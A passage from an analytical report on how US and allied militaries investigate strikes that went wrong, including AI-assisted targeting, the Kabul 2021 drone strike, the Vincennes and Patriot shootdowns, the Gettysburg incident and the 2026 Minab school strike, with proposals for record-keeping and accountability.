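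A military could test this argument in an exercise. It could tell half the analysts that reviewers will examine only the strikes that go wrong, and the other half that reviewers will also examine a random sample of rejected recommendations and judge them on the evidence available at the time. Both groups would see the same targets, including some that the organizers had set the software to misidentify. If the second group rejected more of the bad recommendations without rejecting more of the good ones, the military would know that part of its automation bias came from how it reviews mistakes.

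## How militaries review an operation that went wrong

The US military has at least five ways of reviewing a strike that went wrong, all of them older than targeting software that learns from data. They serve different purposes, and only two are designed to establish whether somebody did something wrong.

### Five kinds of review

Battle damage assessment comes first, and nobody has to order it because it is a routine part of targeting. After the strike on the warehouse that had become a clinic, intelligence staff would compare images from before and after to judge how badly the site was damaged, whether it could still function, and how its loss affected the enemy.

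An after-action review is a discussion among the people who took part in an operation. The US Army developed the method for training in the 1970s. A leader or facilitator takes the group through what they planned, what happened, why, and what to do differently. Nobody has to prove anything, and the notes normally stay within the unit. The clinic's analysts could use the review to complain that their display hides the age of database entries.

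In a civilian casualty assessment, the command responsible for a strike decides whether it probably harmed civilians. The assessment can lead to a condolence letter or a payment. The Pentagon usually publishes only the conclusion, but The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. In one 2015 case in Ramadi, Iraq, US forces bombed a building after seeing a man drag in an "unknown heavy object" that was actually a child. The newspaper describes several such errors and says that none led to a finding of wrongdoing.

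Command investigations and criminal inquiries are the two kinds of review that deal with individual conduct. A commander orders a command investigation to establish the facts, and may then discipline people. Military police or specialist investigators conduct a criminal inquiry when they suspect a crime. Since late 2023, prosecutors independent of the chain of command have decided whether to bring charges of murder or manslaughter, but commanders still decide on lesser offences such as dereliction of duty.

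| Review | Who starts it | Standard of proof | Publication | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | Intelligence and targeting staff | None; analysts state their confidence | Rare | A further strike |
| After-action review | The unit's leader | None | Rare | Changes to training or procedure |
| Civilian casualty assessment | The command responsible | More likely than not | Usually the conclusion only | Condolences or payment |
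| Command investigation | A commander, or a general in serious cases | More likely than not | Only if officials release it | Reprimand, removal, retraining |
| Criminal inquiry | Police or criminal investigators | Beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Trials are usually open, files are not | Prison, dismissal from the service |

### The US Army's command investigation

Army Regulation 15-6 sets out the U.S. Army's general procedure for command investigations. The 2016 edition, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers*, which was in force until June 2025, lets a commander at any level order an ordinary investigation, but an investigation into a death must usually be ordered by a general or another senior officer with the power to convene courts-martial. The investigator must normally outrank anyone whose conduct is in question.

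Officers should not order an investigation into their own policies or decisions. They should pass the case to the next superior commander. In the clinic case, a general who had set the cut-off score or demanded 200 targets by evening should not order the investigation.

Investigators need only show that a finding has more evidence for it than against it. Commanders can order soldiers to testify, although a soldier may refuse to incriminate herself. Investigators cannot compel contractors' employees to testify, only invite them. That could seriously limit an investigation if only employees of the company that built the software understand why it flagged the clinic. The regulation does let commanders appoint assistant investigators with special technical knowledge.

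The investigator may look beyond individual conduct to training, resources and leadership. However, the commander who ordered the investigation sets its scope and usually approves the result, and can change or reject the findings if the evidence allows. A soldier facing punishment based on the report gets written notice and at least ten days to reply. Nobody may publish any part of the report without official approval.

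On 22 June 2025, the U.S. Army issued a new edition of its regulation on investigations (Bracknell, 2025, *The Army’s ‘New’ Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*). It followed a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about discrimination and harassment complaints, but the Army extended the memo's guidance to all administrative investigations (Global Military Justice Reform, 2025, *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations*). Officials now start with a "credibility assessment" to decide whether a complaint deserves further inquiry. An Army official told Task & Purpose that the aim was to reduce the number of investigations (*Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases*).

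The U.S. Army's *Army Dir 2025-07 Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes* (2025) sets a modest threshold for credible information. The information must be enough to make a reasonable commander inquire further, even if it does not yet prove the allegation, but it must also be "attributable or corroborated". Former Air Force lawyer Rachel VanLandingham told Task & Purpose that an anonymous complaint might therefore fail to trigger an investigation. She was talking about abusive commanders, but an analyst who anonymously reported that a system kept flagging clinics could have the same problem. A villager's video of a bombed clinic would have a better chance, since officials could check it against drone footage.

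### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel adds a step between the unit and the criminal investigators. Since 2014, a fact-finding mechanism under the General Staff, staffed by officers from outside the chain of command involved, has examined suspected violations. It passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether the suspicion justifies a criminal investigation. The military publishes summaries of some cases. The mechanism cannot punish anyone, but commanders can act on its findings. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others within days.

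Using officers from outside the chain of command avoids one weakness of the American system, in which commanders often investigate their own subordinates. But the Military Advocate General's department also advises on the legality of attacks, so its head may have to decide whether to investigate a strike that the department's lawyers supported.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. A strike cell in Qatar believed the car was part of another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. No AI recommendation is known to have contributed to the strike.

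Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, to investigate the strike. Said interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings that the people involved had believed the car was an imminent threat and had not broken the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief.

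Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* explains how analysts came to see the driver, Ahmadi, as a threat. Intelligence had linked a Corolla to particular locations, and over eight hours the analysts saw Ahmadi stop at a suspected Islamic State site and someone hand over a computer bag. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so an ordinary errand looked suspicious. The supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat. The inspector general found evidence of a child at the compound in video from two minutes before the strike, but did so by studying the footage carefully and without time pressure.

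The inspector general left discipline to the chain of command. Austin asked the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command, Generals Frank McKenzie and Richard Clarke, to review the findings. They recommended no punishment, and Austin accepted their recommendation in December, as Baldor (2021) reported in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, called the strike a breakdown in process and said it was "not the result of negligence", misconduct or poor leadership, according to SBS's *No US troops to be punished over Kabul drone strike*.

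An honest belief that the car was a threat is a strong defence against a war crimes charge, but it does not rule out administrative measures. Air & Space Forces Magazine listed firing, retraining and withdrawing credentials as possible outcomes. The generals could have chosen any of these, and one of the generals, McKenzie, led the command whose strike cell had made the mistake. The Army's rule on conflicts of interest exists to prevent such situations, but it did not apply to this decision.

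Kirby's explanation also does not establish who was responsible for the process. Because the full report is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether leadership was at fault. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised the findings as too narrow, noting that the inspector general had repeatedly warned against applying them to the wider drone programme. The inspector general's recommendations covered only defensive strikes in cities under time pressure.

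Central Command had also started its own inquiry soon after the strike. In January 2023, The New York Times published 66 redacted pages from it. The newspaper had obtained them through a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Common Dreams quotes the newspaper's finding that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. Officials still said at first that there were "no indications" of civilian harm, and they did not formally acknowledge the deaths until mid-September. The Department of Defense blamed rushed early reviews and said officials had believed its inaccurate statements. If so, the analysts' assessment either did not reach those officials or did not persuade them.

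According to Baldor, in *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing*, a second investigation of a 2019 strike near Baghuz, Syria, found procedural mistakes in the aftermath but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon again disciplined nobody.

If software had flagged the Corolla, the inspector general would also have had to determine whether the analysts found the computer bag suspicious because of the earlier intelligence, the software's score, or both. To do so, he would have needed to know when the score appeared and what the analysts thought before they saw it.

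### Barisha, October 2019

During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US aircraft attacked a van near the Syrian village of Barisha. Two men died, and a third, known as Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Shabibi writes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that Maven had detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project.

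The Pentagon had reviewed the case years earlier, after NPR brought it the survivors' account. It concluded that the men were enemy combatants because they had not stopped after warning shots. Yet the military had found no weapons (NPR, *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants*, 2020).

NPR sued for the confidential report and received a redacted copy, which it describes in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). Troops had fired the warning shots only seconds before the airstrikes, so the men had little chance to respond. The only evidence that the men were combatants was the troops' split-second judgement at night. The reviewers had recommended compiling an intelligence dossier to support that judgement, but NPR (2023) found that officials never did.

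Central Command opened a second review and told NPR (2024) that it had nearly finished and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military ultimately rejected Barakat's claim and never released the review's results.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nothing public suggests that Maven also classified it as hostile. Even if the men were civilians, the strike may not have been a mistaken acceptance in the strict sense, because the software may have recommended only a closer look. A correct detection can still contribute to a bad decision. A sudden alert during a dangerous raid might look like a warning of an attack, especially if the display marks all vehicles the same way it marks threats. An investigator would need to see what appeared on the screen and find out how long the commander had to interpret it.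 People who read the redacted report in 2023 could not have known to ask about either.

### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US soldiers in Jordan. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets. In one of the strikes, a munition hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

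Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that the military sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter in January 2025 that did not explain the strike or mention any process of accountability. That summer, the military acknowledged one civilian casualty from the operation. Al-Rawi's brother said the family received no compensation from the United States.

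When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson cited a "comprehensive internal investigation" and said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because if the records do not show which strikes involved AI, finding no sign of AI in them is very weak evidence that no one used it.

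Moore's statement doesn't settle whether Maven was at fault either. She was describing the operation as a whole, and Maven may not have contributed to this particular strike. Even if it did, the car may have been a valid target, and the fault may have been in the check for bystanders. The Pentagon has released its conclusion that a civilian died, but not the investigation, which might show which explanation is right.

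Military reviews may often overlook the technology used to choose targets. Airwars has examined hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says that none explored it. The omission is understandable because the assessments are meant to establish whether civilians died, but a military that relies on them will learn very little about its software.

### The records an investigator needs

The first requirement is a permanent link between each strike and any AI output that contributed to it. This is feasible because, according to Airwars, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would have to stay attached when an analyst copies the product into a target file. Investigators would then need the records below, both in the clinic example and in a real case.

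| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, with the cut-off score in use | Whether an update introduced the fault, and who else has the same version |
| Input data and the date of each item | Whether the entry calling the clinic a warehouse was out of date |
| The recommendation as it appeared on screen | Whether the analyst could see the entry's age |
| Confidence score | Whether the building only just passed the cut-off |
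| Time spent | Whether the analyst had a realistic chance to check |
| The operator's reasons | What evidence she had apart from the software |
| Rejected recommendations | Whether she ever overruled the software, and whether colleagues had dismissed similar flags |

The input data need dates because the database may change before anyone investigates. If an official corrects a clinic's entry the day after a strike on it, an investigator who opens the database a week later won't see the error. The outdated maps suspected in the Minab school strike raise the same problem. The military also needs a working copy of the model it used, or at least the model's exact output, because an updated version may give a different answer.

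Investigators can easily misread the time an analyst spent on a target. A log may show that the target was open on her screen for three minutes, but not whether she studied it or answered the phone. Her written reasons can help, but only if they are specific. An investigator can compare a note that says "two lorries at 2 a.m., no ambulances, guard at the gate" with the video, but a note that says only "target confirmed" lacks the detail needed for that comparison.

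Software can save most of these records automatically, but analysts need time to write down their reasons. If they handled 5,000 recommendations a day and spent 30 seconds explaining each decision, they would need about 42 hours, more than a sixth of the 240 hours a 20-person team works in a day. A military could reduce this time by requiring a full note for every approved strike and for a random sample of rejections, with a one-click reason for the rest. The rejected cases are also essential for estimating error rates.

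Records must also last long enough for later reviews. The 2016 U.S. Army regulation requires commanders to keep a finished investigation for at least five years, or ten in high-profile cases. That rule doesn't protect the raw logs if nobody opens an investigation. The second review of the Barisha raid was still under way almost five years after the raid. A headquarters that deleted its logs annually would no longer have had the logs from the raid by then.

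### An Australian proposal

The Cove, an Australian Army site, has published a contributor's proposal for an AI-specific review. The proposal is not Australian policy. After an AI-derived strike, the unit would complete an after-action record listing the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target, and any warning about the training data. Higher headquarters would combine the records from different units and use them to revise doctrine.

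The warning would come from a separate "bias-flag" procedure. Staff would flag a recommendation if they did not know where the training data came from, if a partner country had supplied the data, or if someone had recently updated the model. The strike could still go ahead, but the flag would change what the unit had to document and what triggered a review. Operators would also read out the recommendation, confidence score, model identifier and data flag, and the commander would acknowledge each item before authorising the strike.

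With such a record, Central Command would have known whether AI contributed to the strike that killed al-Rawi. Combining the records could also reveal faults that no single unit would notice, for example if four headquarters each struck one building using the same outdated map. Because the trigger is the use of AI rather than a bad outcome, reviewers would see successful strikes as well as failures.

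A review triggered by a strike leaves out every recommendation that an operator rejected. The proposed record doesn't specifically include the date of the input data, the time spent or the operator's reasons, although a unit could add them. Each unit would write its own procedure and decide how long to keep the evidence, so the records might be hard to combine unless headquarters imposed a common format.

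The Cove also links the proposal to the Army's after-action review culture and to command responsibility. An after-action review depends on people speaking freely, and the threat of prosecution discourages them from doing so.

### Learning and punishing

Witnesses have good reason to be careful about what they say when the same investigation is used to learn lessons and to discipline people. An analyst who skipped a check knows best why she did. Perhaps the display was slow, or her supervisor had told her to hurry. Her unit needs to hear this to fix the problem, but a commander may use her admission to discipline her. The 2016 U.S. Army regulation allows commanders to use evidence from a command investigation in any administrative action. The full Kabul report went both to operational commanders, to draw lessons from it, and to the chain of command, to consider accountability.

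A promise never to punish anyone would also protect operators who were careless, and victims' families have a claim to more than improved procedures. Baldor reported that Steven Kwon, who founded the organisation Ahmadi worked for, asked how the military could kill ten people and "hold no one accountable in any way".

Military aviation keeps safety and legal investigations separate because their purposes conflict. After a serious crash, safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their confidential statements to punish them, while legal investigators gather their own evidence. Under the 2016 U.S. Army regulation, the two inquiries can run in parallel, but investigators may be able to share only limited information.

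A similar arrangement would suit AI-assisted strikes, because much of the evidence can come from machines. The safety and disciplinary investigations could both use the logs, video and model output. The disciplinary file would exclude anything an analyst told the safety investigators about her doubts or pressure from her supervisor. Commanders could still punish her if the logs showed that she had approved a target without opening the evidence.

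Deciding who may read the analyst's written reasons is harder. If a disciplinary investigator can read them, analysts may write only what will protect them, and "target confirmed" will become the standard entry. If he cannot, a careful analyst loses her best evidence that a mistake was reasonable. One solution is to let investigators from both investigations read the notes but forbid punishment for an honestly recorded doubt. An analyst could then write "not sure about the age of this data" and pass the target to the colonel, who would have to answer for ignoring the warning.

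A confidential safety review could also be used to hide a failure, particularly if commanders never open the second investigation. Even without a formal separation between the two, the Kabul strike ended with a classified report and nobody was punished. A military could still publish the facts of a strike, the software's role and the changes it has made without revealing what witnesses said in confidence.

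## Investigations of automated air defence: the Vincennes and the Patriot

The public learned almost nothing about the software from the reviews of the Barisha raid and the February 2024 strikes. The public record on air defence failures is much fuller, because crews have worked with automated tracking for decades and investigators have examined both the machines and the people using them. The best-documented cases are the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

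Neither the Vincennes's Aegis system nor Patriot used machine learning. ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, notes that both run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers could trace their failures. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how a trained model goes wrong, but much better evidence of what people do with a machine's output when they have a minute to decide, and of whom investigators blame afterwards.

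### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked many aircraft at once and recorded the data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the recordings to reconstruct the events second by second in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed his findings.

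Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47 GMT from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Aegis detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. Two minutes later the crew began sending radio warnings but got no reply. At about 06:50 an operator picked up a brief signal on the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft and reads its reply code. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter.

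The captain, Will Rogers, told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance he held off, because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. At 06:54:05, with the aircraft about 9 miles away, he turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later and killed all 290 people on board. He had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes, but Crist estimated that Rogers had less than one minute for the final decision. Rogers had spent most of the time before that directing the gun battle.

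| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode II, code 1100, associated with Iranian F-14s | Mode III, code 6760, which the airport's tower had assigned |
| Altitude | Falling | Rising continuously, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Course | Off its route and moving to attack | Inside the civilian airway |

The F-14 signal may have been a real signal from another aircraft. The operator had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground.

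The false altitude is harder to explain. One sailor kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was yelling, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. Medical experts whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the sailor was sure he was watching an attack, his mind may have rejected data that didn't fit. This resembles the confirmation bias that the Air Force inspector general found in the Kabul strike 33 years later. Three colleagues supported the sailor's account, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it independently.

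The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he thought were reliable. This is almost the opposite of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another and neglected an accurate machine. But they had no advice from Aegis to overrule, because it could not identify an aircraft's type and the crew had to make that judgement.

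Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody aboard was culpable. He wrote that, given what Rogers believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". But the design had a serious weakness. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers relied on could not show altitude in real time, so nothing on them contradicted the false report. Crowe recommended looking for a way to show on these screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

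Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and the first false report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Rogers had already held fire once for lack of evidence, which gives Crist's view some support, but by the time of the last report he could not wait much longer.

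Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, since without it the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". He may be right, but part of the fault would then lie with headquarters, because ships had standing instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered a correction after the disaster.

Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the mistakes were not due to negligence and that no officer or sailor would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist had censured one person, but Carlucci had the censure withdrawn, according to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew was still blamed in public, as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict,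 and Time titled its article *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

Witnesses can sincerely remember an attack that never happened, and without the tapes, the crew's version might well have been accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour.

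### A British jet classified as a missile

The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong classification from the machine. Their main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined three friendly-fire incidents. Patriots shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, and a US Navy F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. In the third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

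The Tornado is the best documented of the three. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003 the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. With about one minute to decide, they queried the object's IFF, got no reply and fired.

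The IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed. The software already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for identifying missiles, so the crew were partly repeating its test. A view of the wider airspace would have been more useful, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a better picture they would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly.

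The board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and IFF procedures. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, but the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

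The other three factors were the Tornado's IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions for aircrew. The IFF had probably lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

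The American announcement was much shorter. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command had found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed, but it listed other factors too, which makes it hard to treat the transponder as the whole explanation.

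Clearing the crew seems fair. They fired as the symbol, the rules and their training required, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. By Simpson's argument, any blame would fall on the people who authorised the criteria and the training, but neither the British summary nor the American announcement names them. Those people could have known about one fault the Defense Science Board found, which was that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it.

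The board also complained that there was often too little data to establish exactly why these incidents happened. Fixed rules make a program easier to trace, as ARI argues, but only if someone has saved the inputs and the crew's actions.

### Two aircraft out of how many?

Patriot batteries fired at all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and called the missile defence a substantial success overall. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. Those two losses can give a high or low error rate, depending on what they are divided by.

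| Two friendly aircraft out of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the batteries fired at (nine missiles and two aircraft) | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of a friendly aircraft by a battery | about 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row assumes that each of about 60 batteries could have seen every flight once. This assumption favours the system too much, because many flights never went near a Patriot, but it is consistent with the board's remark that the possible sightings numbered in the millions.

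A pilot who wants to know the danger of a flight needs a rate like the one in the second row, preferably counting only flights within a battery's range. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the rate in the first row, because they already know that the software has classified a target as hostile. On this record, nearly one target in five was friendly. A commander who heard only "1 in 20,500" could easily conclude that checking the software was unnecessary.

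The gap comes from the base rate. By the board's figures, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare mistakes made friendly aircraft a noticeable share of the targets. Suppose Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft. The error rate per flight would be the same, but only 0.2 percent of the targets would have been friendly. Trusting the software would make sense in that war. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but it was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

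The numerator is also uncertain. With only two losses, one more incident would raise the first rate to 25 percent, and one fewer would lower it to 10 percent. The count also excludes friendly aircraft that the software misclassified but nobody fired at, including the fighter that bombed the radar. Crews may have correctly dismissed other false alarms, but the unclassified summary includes no figure for those.

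### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

A more recent Navy investigation concerns the USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, which fired at two US F/A-18s in the early hours of 22 December 2024 as they returned to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. The aircrew of one jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

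This time the equipment was faulty. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, and so had Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on duty did not know the IFF wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators, who called this "expectation and false belief". The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

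As with the Tornado, people treated the lack of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy. How strong a sign it is depends on the equipment. A missile never answers an IFF query. If 1 friendly jet in 100 fails to answer, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, but only twice as likely if a fault stops half the friendly jets from answering. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will badly overrate the evidence.

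The investigators still blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that the investigators found people throughout the chain of command too reliant on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. It also reports that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so he would have had to act quickly, but nobody ordered a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report.

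The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some responsibility. Air Force Times quotes him admitting that he had failed to assess the total risk from poor equipment and limited training. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. A Navy officer also told TWZ that the IFF problem affected the surface fleet generally. Officials praised the contractors for fixing the software quickly, while their investigators faulted a captain who had gone into combat with the faulty version. The captain was not simply a scapegoat, because he had other evidence that the jets were friendly.

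The Navy has not published any punishments. The captain, Justin Hodges, left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times (2025) reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour. A senior official said that the Navy had held people accountable but felt no obligation to publish the results "to the world". Such secrecy can encourage leaks. An account that the downed pilot had shared with squadron mates had already reached social media through a third party, and the investigators linked such leaks to aircrew who were upset at an apparent lack of accountability.

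### Whether the lessons held

Reviewers excused Rogers, the *Vincennes* captain, who killed 290 people with equipment that worked, but condemned the *Gettysburg* captain, who killed nobody and whose equipment was failing. They applied different standards. Crowe considered what was in Rogers's mind, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators judged the decision against the "totality of information available" to the captain. Rogers would have done worse under that test because several consoles near him showed the correct altitude. However, he may have had less time than the *Gettysburg* captain. The Navy has blacked out too much of the *Gettysburg* report for an outsider to compare what the two men knew.

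The remedies matched the causes that investigators had identified. After the *Vincennes*, Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators, and Crowe wanted senior officers to confirm crucial reports before a captain fired. After the Tornado, the RAF's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, repairing the IFF and sharing a better picture of the airspace. After the *Gettysburg*, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and began 15 training initiatives.

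Much of this advice was old by 2024. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Crist had described much the same failure in 1988, when nobody double-checked the altitude. The Defense Science Board's main worries in 2005, unreliable IFF and a poor shared picture, had also recurred. The specific repairs may have worked, but crews were still acting on unchecked information from equipment whose condition they did not know.

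The error rate may have improved despite another friendly-fire shootdown. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year, and more than 30 US warships took part in the fighting over a longer period. One friendly jet shot down in all that activity could be a better record than Patriot's in 2003. The Navy would have to publish how many targets its ships fired at and how many friendly aircraft they wrongly classified as hostile before outsiders could tell.

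Two incidents in 2026 add little on this point. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired the missiles that brought down the jets in March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) had earlier attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another Patriot case. On 4 December another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the investigation is still open. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon will now call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire", so anyone counting them over time will have to search for both terms.

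## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so accounts of how the school became a target come mostly from anonymous officials. The building's history and the origin of the missiles are much better documented.

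### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* uses satellite images and New York Times reporting to date its separation from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. In those years, a fence was built between the building and the base, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that dates the end of the building work to 2017 and describes playground markings in a 2018 image. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The IRGC navy still used the buildings next door,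 which were a lawful target.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) continued to label the school as part of the base. Its target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The replacement is years behind schedule.

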